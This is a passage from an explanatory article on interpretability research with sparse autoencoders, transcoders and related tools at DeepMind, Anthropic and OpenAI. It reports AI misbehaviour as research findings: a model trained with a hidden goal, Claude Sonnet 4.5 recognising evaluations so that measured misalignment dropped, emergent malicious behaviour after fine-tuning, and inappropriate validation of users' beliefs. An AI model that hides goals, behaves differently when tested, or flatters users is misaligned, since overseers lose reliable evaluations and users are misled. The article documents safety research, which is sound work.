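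McDougall and colleagues stored about five times as much data as the original project and trained over a trillion parameters. The compute for one part of the suite is possible to estimate. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and its residual stream vectors contain 5,376 numbers. For the base version, the SAEs with 262,144 latents cover three sites in every layer, with two values of L0 at each. Together they have about a trillion parameters. If the team trained them on 8 billion tokens each, as it did for most of the original suite, they took about

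6 × 1 trillion × 8 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is most of the compute used for the entire original Gemma Scope suite. Gemma Scope 2 also covers four smaller models and has transcoders for every layer, so it probably took more compute than the original.

This large release is compatible with the March decision, because the team had cut back on research into SAEs but not on using them. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that this research was no longer a priority and said it hoped the suite would be useful to others. Callum McDougall did most of the work, adapting the training code from the first suite. The release therefore took a lot of computing but probably little of the team's time, as one would expect if the decision was mainly about what its researchers should work on.

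The methods also mostly came from earlier work. McDougall and colleagues kept the JumpReLU design and added Matryoshka training, which reduces feature absorption by requiring the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. A penalty on very frequent latents, adapted from the team's March experiments, eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The main new technique built multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones without duplicating concepts.

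McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about new SAE designs than about debugging strange behaviour and tracing how a model reaches an answer. They said they built the suite in response to a surge of such work, including Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's move to many layers

Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet could show which concepts were active halfway through the model, but not how the model computed them or used them later. Anthropic said its next step was to link these concepts into circuits, the pathways that turn a prompt into an answer.

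*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first new tool, the crosscoder, in October 2024. Unlike an SAE, a crosscoder reads and reconstructs several layers with a single set of latents. If a concept stays in the residual stream for ten layers, ten SAEs would each need a latent for it, but a crosscoder needs only one. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. However, at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

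In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Ordinary transcoders, like those in Gemma Scope, predict the output of a single MLP. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, for example, the prediction is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

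where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the activations of the latents that read from layers 1, 2 and 3, and D₁₃ contains the directions that the layer 1 latents add to the third MLP's output. A model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 of these decoder matrices, compared with 17 for separate transcoders. The team accepted this cost because the latents could then stand in for the MLPs, which makes it possible to calculate how strongly each latent affects later ones. The loss includes a tanh penalty on the latents, despite the team's poor experience with one in 2024.

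When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest dictionary for it, the most likely next token stayed the same in just 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy ones. To study a single prompt, they added the reconstruction error back and kept the model's original attention patterns. This reproduced the output exactly, but didn't explain what the error contained or why the model moved information from one token to another.

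*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. The dictionary had 30 million latents, nearly as many as the largest one for Sonnet, but spread over all the layers instead of one. The researchers asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

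This is stronger evidence of intermediate reasoning than the Kobe Bryant example from Sonnet, because the researchers predicted how latents would affect one another and then tested those predictions on the original model. They also found that Haiku sometimes plans rhymes. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and changing these latents altered the ending. They found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

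By their own rough estimate, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in the successful cases they captured only a small part of what the model did. Circuit tracing can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but at this success rate a safety team could not rely on it to explain an arbitrary answer.

### Dictionaries in Anthropic's audits

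Anthropic has also tested dictionaries in audits, where researchers look for problems in a model before its release or practise on one with a planted flaw. In one exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it without knowing what it was. The DeepMind team counted extracting such a goal with SAEs among the method's successes. Marks later pointed out that searching the model's training data by meaning had also worked well, which makes the SAE result less impressive.

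The 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a more practical test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for starting with simple methods.

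In Anthropic's small 2024 comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, latents mostly outperformed such vectors. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is only one case, but it addressed a real problem that wasn't chosen because a latent already worked on it.

### A new method at Anthropic in 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers posted the Claude 3 Sonnet paper to the preprint server arXiv, two years after first publishing it. In the abstract, they write that the set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They had admitted similar limitations in 2024, so two more years of work had not solved the problem.

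The same month, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that turns an activation vector into a written explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the change: SAEs and circuit diagrams had taught the company a great deal, but they "don't speak for themselves", so researchers still had to work out what their outputs meant.

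In an automated test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data, which addresses the weakness Marks had noted in the hidden-goal exercise. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the tool's lead authors, had also led the 2025 study that found little benefit from SAE probes.

Anthropic continued to work on SAEs after it introduced the new tool. In June 2026, it published notes from its fellowship programme on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. The researchers described SAEs as a valuable tool.

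### OpenAI's smaller dictionaries

In 2025, OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow subject starts behaving maliciously on unrelated ones. OpenAI had found that reading a model's written reasoning helped to explain its behaviour, but warned that this might not remain true and that the method does not work for models that produce none. Studying activations avoided both problems.

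The dictionary had 2 million latents, an eighth as many as the GPT-4 dictionary, and covered a middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. The researchers looked for latents whose activity had risen most during fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one and had a language model grade the answers. They found several latents for misaligned personas, which made a normal model misbehave when turned up and improved a misaligned model's behavior when turned down.

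OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published that December, covers latents whose activity had fallen instead. The latent that fell most responded to instructional and explanatory text, and was especially active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Turning it back up reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model the team tested, and made less than 1% of answers incoherent.

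A large change in activity does not prove that a latent causes the behaviour, and measuring a change requires two versions of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoided both problems by estimating each latent's effect within a single model:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at a token, ā is the average vector, and d is the latent's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the model's loss on a particular answer with respect to the activations. A large positive δ means the latent made that answer more likely. Steering with 2 million latents one at a time would take too much compute, but this estimate needs only one gradient calculation for all of them. Anthropic had used a similar shortcut on Sonnet.

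The team compared good and bad answers to the same prompts, using 35 pairs for emergent misalignment and 148 for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same latent, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both cases. Turning it up increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. Nobody had expected the two problems to share a cause, so the result supports using SAEs for discovery. But the team compared only different ways of choosing SAE latents, and a simpler steering vector might have worked as well.

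### Training models with sparse weights

OpenAI also tried to avoid the need for a dictionary. On 13 November 2025, it announced a project led by Leo Gao, who had done most of the engineering for its GPT-4 dictionary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models in which most of the weights, or connections, are zero. This makes the model itself sparse, whereas an SAE only gives a sparse description of a model. For each of several simple tasks, the team removed every part of the model that the task did not require and studied the small circuit that remained.

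OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the work as a response to the dense web of connections in ordinary models. According to a listener's notes on a talk by Gao, a more specific reason is that SAEs do not explain how a feature in one layer leads to a feature in the next, and when researchers use transcoders to fill that gap, the errors build up from layer to layer.

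The resulting circuits were often small enough to draw on a whiteboard. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made models less capable, although larger models improved the trade-off. In a forum post about the paper, Gao wrote that weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so OpenAI will probably never train a frontier model this way directly. An SAE, by contrast, works on a model that a company already has.

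By May 2026, Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who had worked on OpenAI's SAE research, were at Anthropic. Wu, a core contributor to the GPT-4 dictionary, also helped supervise a replication of the sparse-weight experiments, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. It reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computations, so training a model to be readable may not solve the faithfulness problem either.
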